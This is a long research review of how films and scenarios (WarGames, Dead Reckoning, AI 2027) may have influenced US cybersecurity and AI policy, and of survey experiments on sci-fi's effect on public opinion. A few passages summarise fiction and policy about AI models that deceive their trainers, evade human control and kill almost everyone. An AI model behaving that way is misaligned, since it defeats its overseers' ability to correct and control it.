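*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), written for the NSA's own history programme, gives another account of the directive, in which the film plays no part. In this account, the driving force was a small group of National Security Council staff under Kenneth deGraffenreid, who "pushed hard for NSA involvement". Federal agencies had been quarrelling since the Carter years over who should control the protection of government communications. Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, had stalled Carter's White House because he hoped the next one would make a better decision. The Pentagon had set up a Computer Security Center under an NSA official in January 1981, more than two years before the film.

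Johnson, an official historian with access to the files, lists several reasons for the directive: Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy, the exposure of the Walker spy ring, and concern about break-ins to computers. The exposure of the Walker ring cannot have been a cause, because John Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. Johnson's explanation, too, may have been put together partly in hindsight.

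A CIA routing sheet of 7 September 1983 is more useful than either history because an official wrote it while the work was going on. It accompanies an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official reported that deGraffenreid had convened a working group to rewrite a November 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. At the group's first meeting, on 29 August, members received a draft prepared by the NSA.

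That meeting was twelve weeks after the screening at Camp David, so Reagan's question could have started the work. But the NSA already had a text to hand out, and the stated purpose was to update an old policy. The CIA official did not mention the film or the president's question. The official wrote that the draft's addition of computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and the NSA's part in it was controversial.

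A revised policy on telecommunications was therefore probably coming anyway. It is less certain that the policy would have covered computers in 1984, over the objections of other agencies, if Reagan had not recently been asking about computer break-ins. A document from the summer of 1983 showing that somebody ordered the review because of his question would largely settle the matter. Kaplan refers to memos from this period but quotes none that gives the film as the reason.

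Even if the rival explanation is right, the film could still have mattered. Besides focusing events, Kingdon described how officials keep proposals ready and wait for a problem that lets them bring those proposals forward. On that account, the problem is also a cause, but only if a proposal is waiting. If nobody at the NSA had wanted authority over computer security, Vessey might have brought back the same alarming answer and nothing more would have happened.

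The officials who were waiting had also indirectly helped with the script. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote a paper warning that anyone with the right skills could get into a networked computer and roam around inside it. Ware later sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was a friend of Latham's. When Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, wondered whether a boy could really dial into NORAD, they happened to ask Ware, who told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. The film thus took an expert's neglected warning past the bureaucracy to the president, who then asked the experts about it. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "*WarGames* effect" and thinks that many scientific advisers hope for it.

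### The computer crime laws

Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that *WarGames* also led to the first federal laws against hacking, and that clips from the film were shown at key committee hearings. At a hearing on 14 July 1983, Ron Wyden, then a congressman from Oregon, said that anyone who had seen the film knew that "infiltration of computer systems is no game at all". The House Committee on Small Business' printed record of the hearing, *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act* (1983), shows that Wyden's own bill provided only for a task force, guidelines and an information centre for small firms. It contained no new penalties, because the subcommittee's chairman doubted that Congress was ready to define the crime. The House report on the 1984 computer crime bill described the film's portrayal of automatic dialling and access as realistic.

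Congress had taken up the subject before the film, however. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a bill of that name in September 1982, nine months before *WarGames* opened. In April 1984 the Justice Department had its own draft with the same title. *Computer Crime Legislation* (Roberts, 1984), a memo by a White House lawyer who later became chief justice, explained that the department was in a hurry because Congressman William Hughes was going to move ahead with his own bill on 26 April unless the administration sent one first.

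Real break-ins were in the news as well. In 1982 and 1983, a group of young people from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after their telephone area code, broke into dozens of computer systems, including one at the nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos. One of them, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified before a House subcommittee on 26 September 1983. *How ‘The 414s’ Hacking for Video Game High Scores Led to Federal*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, describes Patrick as a fan of *WarGames*. The film's influence on Congress cannot now be separated from that of the arrests that summer. Legislators who had seen the film could picture the break-ins, which also made its plot hard to dismiss as fantasy.

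In 1984 Congress passed a first, narrow law on hacking, which among other things made it a felony to access classified information on a computer without authorisation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 broadened it and is still the main federal law on hacking. *WarGames* probably brought these bills publicity and perhaps sped them up. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) goes further, tracing the law back to Vessey's answer to Reagan. The 1982 hearing makes that hard to accept, since Congress already had a federal bill under consideration before Reagan asked his question.

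### What became of the directive

Opposition to NSDD-145 began inside the government. *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, an undated paper in the CIA's files, reviews the proposed directive point by point. It questions whether a military agency should protect private information and calls for the attorney general to look into the matter. It also predicts that the NSA would take over security work from the CIA, the Energy Department and the National Bureau of Standards, and warns that agencies would lose the right to buy their own word processors.

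Some of these complaints seem to have had an effect. An undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* made securing "certain private sector information" a national responsibility, but the version Reagan signed made the government responsible only for offering assistance.

That did not satisfy Congress. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and defender of civil liberties, objected that the NSA's job was to spy on foreigners and that a classified presidential order should not give it a role in Americans' computers. Johnson adds that the Commerce Department fought the NSA behind the scenes because it stood to lose its own part in computer security. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, however, described the directive as a positive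 step. But in October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) set rules for government data that was not secret, and critics saw this as the start of a much wider system of control. The administration withdrew that policy in March 1987.

The Computer Security Act of 1987 then left the NSA responsible for national security systems and made the civilian Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for other federal computers. The NSA gave the bureau technical advice. A later White House directive covered only national security systems.

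Popular accounts overstate the defeat. According to Johnson, the NSA dominated the committee Reagan created and housed its secretariat in NSA offices, but MEL Magazine reports that the committee was never formed. Kalat writes in *What Hollywood Has Taught the US Government about Cybersecurity* that the directive was "all but abandoned" and that the NSA was left with military computers only.

### Whether the remedy fitted

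In *WarGames*, a boy gets into a military computer that the military has allowed to decide when to fire. The directive and the crime laws dealt with people breaking into computers, but not with letting computers make that decision.

Many people noticed the second. The critic Roger Ebert, whose review is quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, thought the film's message was that an overconfident thinking machine would one day blow everyone up. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the screenwriters over drinks that he loved their message about keeping humans in the loop. He said that the Defense Department was always trying to get him to take humans out so that things could move faster, and that there had been false alarms. Weinberg remembers the audience at Camp David thinking about accidental nuclear war.

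Reagan's "something like this" could have meant a break-in or a computer starting a war. Kaplan's article follows the quotation with a second question, about whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers, but that question is outside the quotation marks and reads as Kaplan's explanation. New America's retelling puts it inside the quotation marks, as part of what Reagan said. Vessey's question went to an official who knew about break-ins, and the answer was about break-ins. The film got national leaders to consider the problem that the responsible officials already understood and wanted to work on.

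David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, believes that the government also put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film. Lewis names no order or rule that did so, and NSDD-145 contains no such provision. Decades later, in November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The fit was imperfect even for break-ins. The subcommittee that heard Neal Patrick found in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984) that the media consistently focused on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from staff with authorised access. At the July hearing, Wyden had described a dismissed employee of a small firm who left instructions in its computer that, six months after he had gone, cancelled the records of what customers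 owed. The firm advertised in the local paper to find out who its debtors were, and then closed.

*WarGames* drew attention to the more glamorous kind of intruder, but the subcommittee learned about the duller and more serious kind at the same hearings where a teenage hacker was a star witness. The film's misleading emphasis led legislators to hear from people who could correct it, which is some evidence against the view that attention to a dramatic risk must crowd out attention to an ordinary one.

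### *Dead Reckoning* and Biden's order

The evidence for *Dead Reckoning*'s influence is one remark by Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden at Camp David. As Boak and O'Brien reported, Reed said that if the president "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The remark is wry, but taken literally it means that the film added to a worry Biden already had. Reed did not say that the film led to the executive order or changed anything in it.

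The Biden administration was working on AI policy before the film opened on 12 July 2023. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and NIST had issued a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. In May the heads of leading AI companies came to the White House. In June Biden met civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. On 21 July, nine days after the release, the administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Over these months Biden's Cabinet and his science advisory council each devoted two meetings to AI.

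Reed said Biden had also seen worrying examples of real AI, including fake images of himself and his dog, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Some of its main provisions can be compared with the actions of the Entity, the film's rogue AI.

- Developers of the most powerful models had to give the government their safety test results. This would apply to a company whose model was at risk of escaping. The Entity, however, began as a state's weapon, and the order left military and intelligence uses of AI largely to a separate memorandum.
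- The definition of a powerful model included one that could allow "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. This is the nearest the order comes to the film, but researchers had been writing about such behaviour for years.
- The Commerce Department had to produce guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The Entity imitates one of the heroes' colleagues over the radio, so the match looks good. But Boak and O'Brien trace this provision to the fake images and cloned voices Biden had seen, and to his worry about telephone scams against older people.
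- NIST had to develop standards for testing AI before release, which was an extension of the civilian role it had received in the dispute over NSDD-145.
- Other sections dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers, subjects that have no counterpart in the film.

The order's breadth is much more consistent with the months of meetings than with the influence of *Dead Reckoning*. An order written to prevent the film's events would have been shorter and more unusual.

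President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. But the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

#### From "worry" to "inspired"

In *Fortune*'s coverage, the film's role grew within two days. The magazine ran the Associated Press report by Boak and O'Brien on 30 October. On 1 November it published its own article, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023). The rest of the headline named the Tom Cruise film as that factor, and Hagy and Jones wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.

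Hagy and Jones quoted Reed's sentence correctly but had no new evidence about the film. They also wrote that the order had been months in the making, that it was unclear when Biden had watched the film, and that he was "impressed and alarmed" by AI before he watched it. Reed had used those words, but in Boak and O'Brien's quotation he did not say whether he meant before or after the film. If Biden was already alarmed before he watched it, that weakens Hagy and Jones's own headline.

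According to the headline, the White House itself had named a film as a driving force behind American AI policy, but a reader who finished the article could work out that the film had probably changed little. The headline version encourages campaigners who want to commission films, and it suits critics who think that AI regulation rests on science fiction.

### *AI 2027* and the vice-president

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers, describes month by month how a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, until one of its models begins to deceive the people training it. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills almost everyone, and another in which the company slows down long enough to regain control. Unlike the two films, the scenario came with estimates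 and technical arguments, and its writers wanted officials to take it seriously as a forecast.

In May 2025 Vance gave an interview to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had recently had Kokotajlo on his podcast. Vance said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the episode. He did not name *AI 2027*, but he almost certainly meant it. Later reports that the vice-president had read the scenario are therefore fair, but it would not be fair to report that it had convinced him.

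Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. The scenario includes much the same dilemma at its fork, but the dilemma is common in American debate about AI, and Vance could have met it almost anywhere. Three months earlier, at a summit in Paris, he had said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He sounded less certain in the interview, but he was answering a different kind of question in a longer conversation.

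No measure can be traced to his reading. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes recommendations that a worried reader of *AI 2027* would welcome, such as research on understanding and controlling AI systems and testing the strongest models for national security risks. But Trump had ordered the plan in January, before the scenario came out, and most of it was about removing regulation and building faster, whereas racing ahead leads to the bad ending in the scenario. The executive order of June 2026 came more than a year after the interview, and so much had happened in AI by then that only a document or a witness could connect the order to his reading. Kokotajlo's best-known appearance before legislators, in September 2026, followed a real breach.

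### The three cases side by side

| Link in the chain | *WarGames* | *Dead Reckoning* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Reagan, 4 June 1983 | Biden, between July and October 2023 | Vance, by May 2025 |
| Belief or fear | Reagan wanted to know if it could happen | Added to existing worry, according to Reed | No stated change of mind |
| Importance | Reagan raised it at a meeting about arms talks | AI was already a priority | Unknown |
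| Official attention | An inquiry by Vessey within a week | Under way for months | No known inquiry |
| Measure | NSDD-145, which officials were already preparing or soon began to prepare | Executive Order 14110, probably in preparation before Biden saw the film | None traced to the scenario |
| Fit | Partial for intruders, none for automated launch | Partial, and mostly for other reasons | Nothing to assess |

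*WarGames* has by far the strongest claim to have influenced a leader, because it is the only case in which a leader did something his staff had not planned. Reagan asked a named person a question and got an answer. Biden had been discussing AI with scientists and executives for months before a film could have influenced him. Stories may have the most influence on leaders who have heard little about the subject from anyone else. If so, those leaders are also the least able to judge whether a story is accurate, and Reagan was fortunate that Lasker and Parkes had consulted Ware.

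These three cases are little evidence of how often stories influence national leaders, since we know of them only because somebody in or near the White House talked about them. Kaplan himself remarks that films rarely influence public policy. Weinberg recalls that the Reagans showed a film at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights from their first weekend there, which must come to hundreds over eight years. Nobody has written an article on the policies that followed nearly all of those films, presumably because there were none. *The Terminator*, released the year after *WarGames*, is also about a computer that starts a nuclear war and is far better known, but it is not known to have led to a directive.

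The people who tell these stories also have reasons to like them. Screenwriters and their advisers enjoy thinking they changed history, and a president who worries about a film villain makes a good news story. Sceptical witnesses have motives too. Weinberg, who insists that films did not shape Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, was defending a former employer against the charge that he confused films with reality.

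Lists of successes tend to count influence as a success regardless of its results. In March 1983, three months before he saw *WarGames*, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. According to New America, he took language for the speech from reports by a council led by two science fiction writers, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, and hardly consulted his own experts. Niven and Pournelle had more access to the president than Lasker and Parkes did, but the government spent billions of dollars on the plan and got very little working defence from it.

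Influence can also go unrecorded. A minister frightened by a film may prefer to cite a report, and an adviser who read *AI 2027* may never mention it. The known cases could therefore understate how often stories influence officials, while overstating how often such stories lead to laws. The Reagan Library's list of the films Reagan watched would allow a fairer test. *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* (Rogoway, 2019) used the list to date the *WarGames* screening. A historian could take every film on it, not just *WarGames*, and search the papers from the week after each screening for a question from the president.

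## Experiments with films and fictional images

Case histories of leaders lack a comparison group, but researchers can create one by showing a film to half their volunteers and something else to the other half. If they assign the volunteers at random, the two halves should be similar in age, politics and temperament, so a clear difference in their opinions afterwards is probably due to the film.

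Some research on films has no comparison group either. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, describes a 2024 study by Kumar and Rukmini in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Nearly half then said that a technological "takeover" was realistic. Pintér points out that the study does not show what the students thought beforehand. They might have given the same answer after watching films on other subjects.

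Most of these experiments expose people to a story once, often for a few minutes, and ask for their opinions straight afterwards. Even with random assignment, they cannot show whether a change in opinion lasts, what years of such stories do, or how a president would react. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) suggest in *The Science Fiction Science Method* that many scientists avoid experiments on future technologies because the threats to validity are so serious, and they recommend more immersive methods.

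The control group is also a problem, because its members have grown up with the same films as everyone else. In a book quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre wondered how the debate on autonomous weapons would differ if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. No experiment can answer that, because almost every adult has heard of the Terminator. A student in Budapest quoted in *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." An experiment measures only the effect of one more exposure, which could be almost nothing even if earlier exposures had a large effect.

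### Science fiction and autonomous weapons

Many specialists are sure that films shape what the public thinks about AI. The experts Jennifer Chubb and colleagues interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence on public perception and mentioned *The Terminator* most often.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a version of this belief in a study published in 2018. They used a 2013 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. This subject is related to rogue AI but distinct from it, because an autonomous weapon that attacks the targets its operators intended has not gone rogue. The study is still relevant because supporters and opponents of a ban on these weapons both assumed that killer-robot films had affected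 public opinion.

The survey randomly varied its wording and the order of its questions. Some respondents read about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots". Half of the respondents were first asked which well-known films and series on a list they had seen, and then answered the questions about weapons. The other half answered the weapons questions first. Asking about the films and series first was meant to prime respondents, which means bringing these to mind so that they might influence the next answers.

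In their summary for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research, Young and Carpenter reported that neither change had a significant effect (one larger than chance would often produce) on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if the survey had asked about films first. This held only for the most devoted viewers. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

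The survey randomly assigned some respondents to answer the film questions first, so the extra opposition among devoted viewers in that group is experimental evidence that a reminder affected them, though they were a small part of the sample. Any difference between viewers of *The Terminator* and viewers of *Star Trek* is only a correlation. People who already distrust machines may choose films in which machines are the enemy, and the survey cannot separate that from an effect of the films. Surveys that link science fiction to enthusiasm for technology have the same weakness. For example, Brewer and Cuddy found in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* that Americans who watched more science fiction were more in favour of copying human minds into computers.

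The treatment was also very mild, because ticking a box to say that one has seen *The Terminator* is not much like watching it. Young and Carpenter concluded that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but they showed only that a reminder of such fiction has no detectable effect on most people.

Their second argument was that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. This is good evidence that people had their own reasons, but weaker evidence about where those reasons came from. In the Budapest interviews, 8 of the 60 students said that science fiction had not influenced them, and 7 of those 8 had brought it up without being asked.

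### The dispute over "killer robots"

Carpenter had published the result on wording in 2013, soon after the survey. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had just begun, and critics objected to its name. Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind it, relied on scare tactics. Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the accusation made sense only if the words "killer robots" increased people's fear.

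Carpenter's survey asked 1,000 people about machines that choose their own targets. Half read a description in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". Respondents also answered a question about either a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Answers to the different wordings differed by less than the survey's margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

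With 500 people reading each version, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points. The label therefore probably had no large effect, but the test could easily have missed a small one. The 2018 study almost certainly used the same survey, with a more careful statistical analysis, so it is not a second confirmation.

A reader of the blog had the opposite worry, that a comic-book label would make a serious problem easy to laugh off. Carpenter replied that the test was meant to detect an effect in either direction and found little. The worry may still apply to rogue AI, since Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people can dismiss real concerns about AI for resembling film plots. Their interviews do not show how often this happens.

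Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected to what Carpenter and others inferred from the public's opposition, though he did not dispute the label test. In a 2016 article, he repeated a version of Carpenter's question and got a similar result, with 48 per cent of respondents opposed to autonomous weapons and 38 per cent in favour. Support was higher among other respondents who were given some context, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives.

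The disagreement mattered to the legal case for a ban. Human Rights Watch had cited the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Convention that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the law does not cover a case. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the clause, because the opposition depended on context.

Carpenter argued, again on Duck of Minerva, that leading questions can get almost any answer, and that Horowitz's all pushed respondents in the same direction. He had asked people to suppose that the weapons were useful but never that they killed civilians. Carpenter wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to object if a survey had described weapons that "went haywire, turned on their masters".

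Horowitz answered that people never form opinions on foreign policy without context. Most know little about autonomous weapons, so a question without context records a first reaction that political debate may soon change. Even a question without context is slanted, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones for that reason alone. He said he had left out a version with inferior weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to test how firm that opposition was.

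In a reply below Horowitz's post, Carpenter objected to his inference about conscience, not to survey experiments as such. The law requires commanders to weigh military need against humanity, but Horowitz had told people only about the military need. Carpenter wrote that he was "asking people to turn their consciences off long enough to answer".

Carpenter has the better argument on the legal point, because a survey that presents only a weapon's advantages cannot show what people think is right once they have considered both sides. But Horowitz was right that opinion on the subject changes, and a 2026 cross-national experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, starts from the same puzzle. Its introduction adds that American experiments have often used "terrorist" targets, which may have made approval look higher than it is.

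In the two surveys, people's responses changed with what they believed the weapon would do, but not detectably with its name alone. A film about a rogue AI shows its audience a sequence of things a machine might do, so these results do not rule out that a plot could frighten people even though a label did not. A more relevant test would have been the version with weapons that turn on their masters, which Carpenter mentioned only to make a point.

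### Frightening words and film stills

Pictures from films have long accompanied news about AI. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of new technologies, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of images of AI on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI, then saw one of four texts and one of four sets of images. Both were randomly assigned, which made sixteen combinations.

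The "social progress" text was a single sentence saying that, according to some people, AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" text, also one sentence, said that some people warn that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. The images showed virtual assistants (an Amazon speaker and the Siri logo), two friendly-looking household robots, or menacing film AIs (a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron from an *Avengers* film). One group saw no image. Respondents then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (against AI) to 4 (in favour).

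The texts changed support only slightly. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55 times in 100. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no sentence, who averaged 2.50, so the experiment does not show that the frightening sentence reduced support below its usual level. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55. This group is the closest to ordinary life, because most of the public hears both kinds of claim about AI.

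None of the images, including the Terminator, had a significant effect on its own, but they made a small difference in combination with the texts. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening sentence and saw the film AIs. This gap of about half a point can't be credited to the Terminator, because the two groups had also read opposite sentences. Chance probably widened the gap too, since these were the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each. Even the lowest group was slightly more for AI than against it.

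Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the pictures were too ambiguous to shape people's views unless a sentence made the message clear. If that is right, a picture of the Terminator does little harm above a dull article about regulation but may slightly strengthen the message of an alarming one.

Nobody in the experiment watched a film, and the pictures from films had no effect by themselves. Pintér's review therefore overstates the result in concluding that science fiction films may fundamentally influence public acceptance of AI.

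### Longer exposure to fiction

A sentence or a still picture is a poor substitute for a story, in which people follow a character and want to know what happens. Two groups of researchers used material that was more like a story.

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction with 971 people. None of the experiments was about AI. Some participants read passages and watched film clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government. In the first experiment, another group was given *Divergent*, a similar series. The second experiment included a group shown violent scenes from *Fast and Furious*, to check whether violence alone was responsible for any effect, and the third included a group given a factual account of protests in Thailand. Each experiment also had a group that saw nothing. Participants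 in the first experiment were mostly adults in their twenties, thirties or older, and those in the other two were students.

Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust. Across the three experiments, armed rebellion received an average rating of 27 from people exposed to *The Hunger Games* and 20 from those who saw nothing, while violent protest received 27 and 21. Ratings of peaceful civil disobedience did not change. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance, but the difference for armed rebellion is large enough to remain significant under a stricter test.

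The comparison with the Thai protests helps separate the effect of fiction from that of factual reports. Students given *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest seven points higher than students who had read about and watched real protesters. However, this comparison uses only one pair of stories, and the fictional one was written to thrill. In the third experiment taken by itself, the difference between *The Hunger Games* and no story was too small to rule out chance.

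The experiments found no sign that dystopian fiction makes people trust politicians less or feel powerless, although *It's the End of the World and They Know It* describes that as the conventional view. Researchers who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the stories had no effect. Researchers studying AI stories could likewise miss an effect if they ask only whether people support AI. A film in which a few heroes defeat a rogue AI might not change viewers' general opinion of AI but might make them more willing to approve of sabotaging a data centre, though nobody appears to have tested this.

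For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students an entire film. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with failing memory and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The students answered questions straight afterwards and again about two weeks later.

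The friendly robot film helped students imagine more clearly what a care robot would do, but those who had seen it were hardly more willing to use one than the others. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale of how clearly they could imagine what the robot would do, and almost all of that difference remained two weeks later. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points on a five-point scale, well within what chance would produce, and it was no larger after two weeks.

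The claim about acceptance rests on a chain of statistical links. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted better with their lives and values, and those students were more willing to use one. Random assignment supports only the first link. The others are correlations, and students who already liked the thought of a robot carer might well have picked up more of the details. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a clearer idea of a technology may also put people off, which would explain why the overall effect was close to zero.

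They also describe two earlier experiments that bear on rogue AI. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In the other, by Rapp and colleagues, readers used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from a realistic one. Audiences apparently discount what they learn from a far-fetched story but don't ignore it. If so, a sober scenario with dates and real institutions might change beliefs more than a far-fetched film.

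| Study | People | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | 1,000 | The label "killer robots", or questions about films | No significant effect overall; more opposition among devoted science fiction viewers |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 | One or two sentences, with or without images | 0.18 points out of 4 between the two opposing texts; no effect of images alone |
| Jones and Paris | 971, in three experiments | Passages and clips from dystopian fiction, not about AI | Armed rebellion 7 points more justified out of 100; trust unchanged |
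| Appel and colleagues | 56 | A full-length film about a friendly robot | Clearer idea of robots by 1 point on a 5-point scale; no overall effect on willingness to use one |

The smallest study produced the largest effect, and the largest study produced one of the smallest. Part of the reason is probably that a whole film influences people more than a sentence does. But small experiments can detect only large effects, and teaching people what a care robot does is much easier than changing their minds about whether they want one.

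None of these researchers asked whether AI had become more important to people relative to other issues, so their results cover only beliefs and attitudes.

### Before and after chatbots

All four studies also predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so their participants had never used a chatbot like it. The survey on autonomous weapons dates from 2013, and the most recent data, from Bingaman and colleagues, are from 2020. Most participants knew AI mainly from films or smart speakers.

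Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 Hungarian students in 2021 and 2022 and another 30 in 2024 and 2025. The later group relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience, and talked more about false information and job losses. Some thought real AI had shown the films to be exaggerated, while others thought the films might not be so unrealistic if a machine could already talk so fluently. Interviews with students in one city cannot show what caused the shift, but they are a good reason not to apply the older effect sizes to the public of 2026.

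The interviews also suggest that experimenters may have been looking for the wrong kind of effect. When asked to imagine a bad future with AI, students readily described machine uprisings, often naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. When asked to imagine a good one, many described little more than better household appliances. Yet most did not expect the uprisings to happen as shown, or thought they were one or two centuries away. Films seem to have influenced what students could easily imagine more than what they expected, and a survey that asks people whether they support AI would not detect this.

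No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to watch a film about rogue AI. Recent researchers have mostly used factual or argumentative material, such as the written warnings of catastrophe that Hoes and Gilardi used. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could have minds expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff. Of this group, 50 per cent chose a pro-robot organisation for a donation, compared with 40 per cent of the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. The result is a reason not to guess an audience's reaction from a film's plot, since in many films the machine becomes frightening when it acquires a mind.

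*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a check that makes a null result easier to interpret. The study mainly compares articles that describe AI systems in human terms with articles that do not. Participants answer questions, read a packet of articles and answer again. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks to test whether a single reading session can shift opinion at all. If the Doomsday packet changes people's answers and human-sounding language does not, the language probably has little effect. If neither changes them, the method may be at fault. Carpenter's label test and the 2020 experiment with film stills had no such check, so it is unclear whether killer robots left public opinion unchanged or the surveys were not sensitive enough to detect a change.

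## Experiments with warnings about catastrophe

Much of the research on explicit warnings about AI, such as headlines, news articles and campaign messages, responds to the objection that talk of an AI takeover crowds out concern about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation.

### The crowding-out objection

People can make this objection without believing that a takeover is impossible, as long as they believe that attention is limited and that the takeover story gets more than its share. In 2023, Blake Richards and three other researchers described in the magazine *Noema* how a whole society can end up focused on the same thing, because people and institutions have limited attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A machine that escapes its makers is also easier to describe than a hiring program that rejects slightly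 too many women. An expert quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that an easy story "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public debate handles risk, quotes this editorial and critics in the *Washington Post* who complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. That article also questions whose fears count, because a debate about extinction overlooks harms that people in poorer countries already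 live with.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical harms shifts both money and legislators' attention. A month later Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at the large AI company Meta, also warned against letting speculation crowd out nearer problems.

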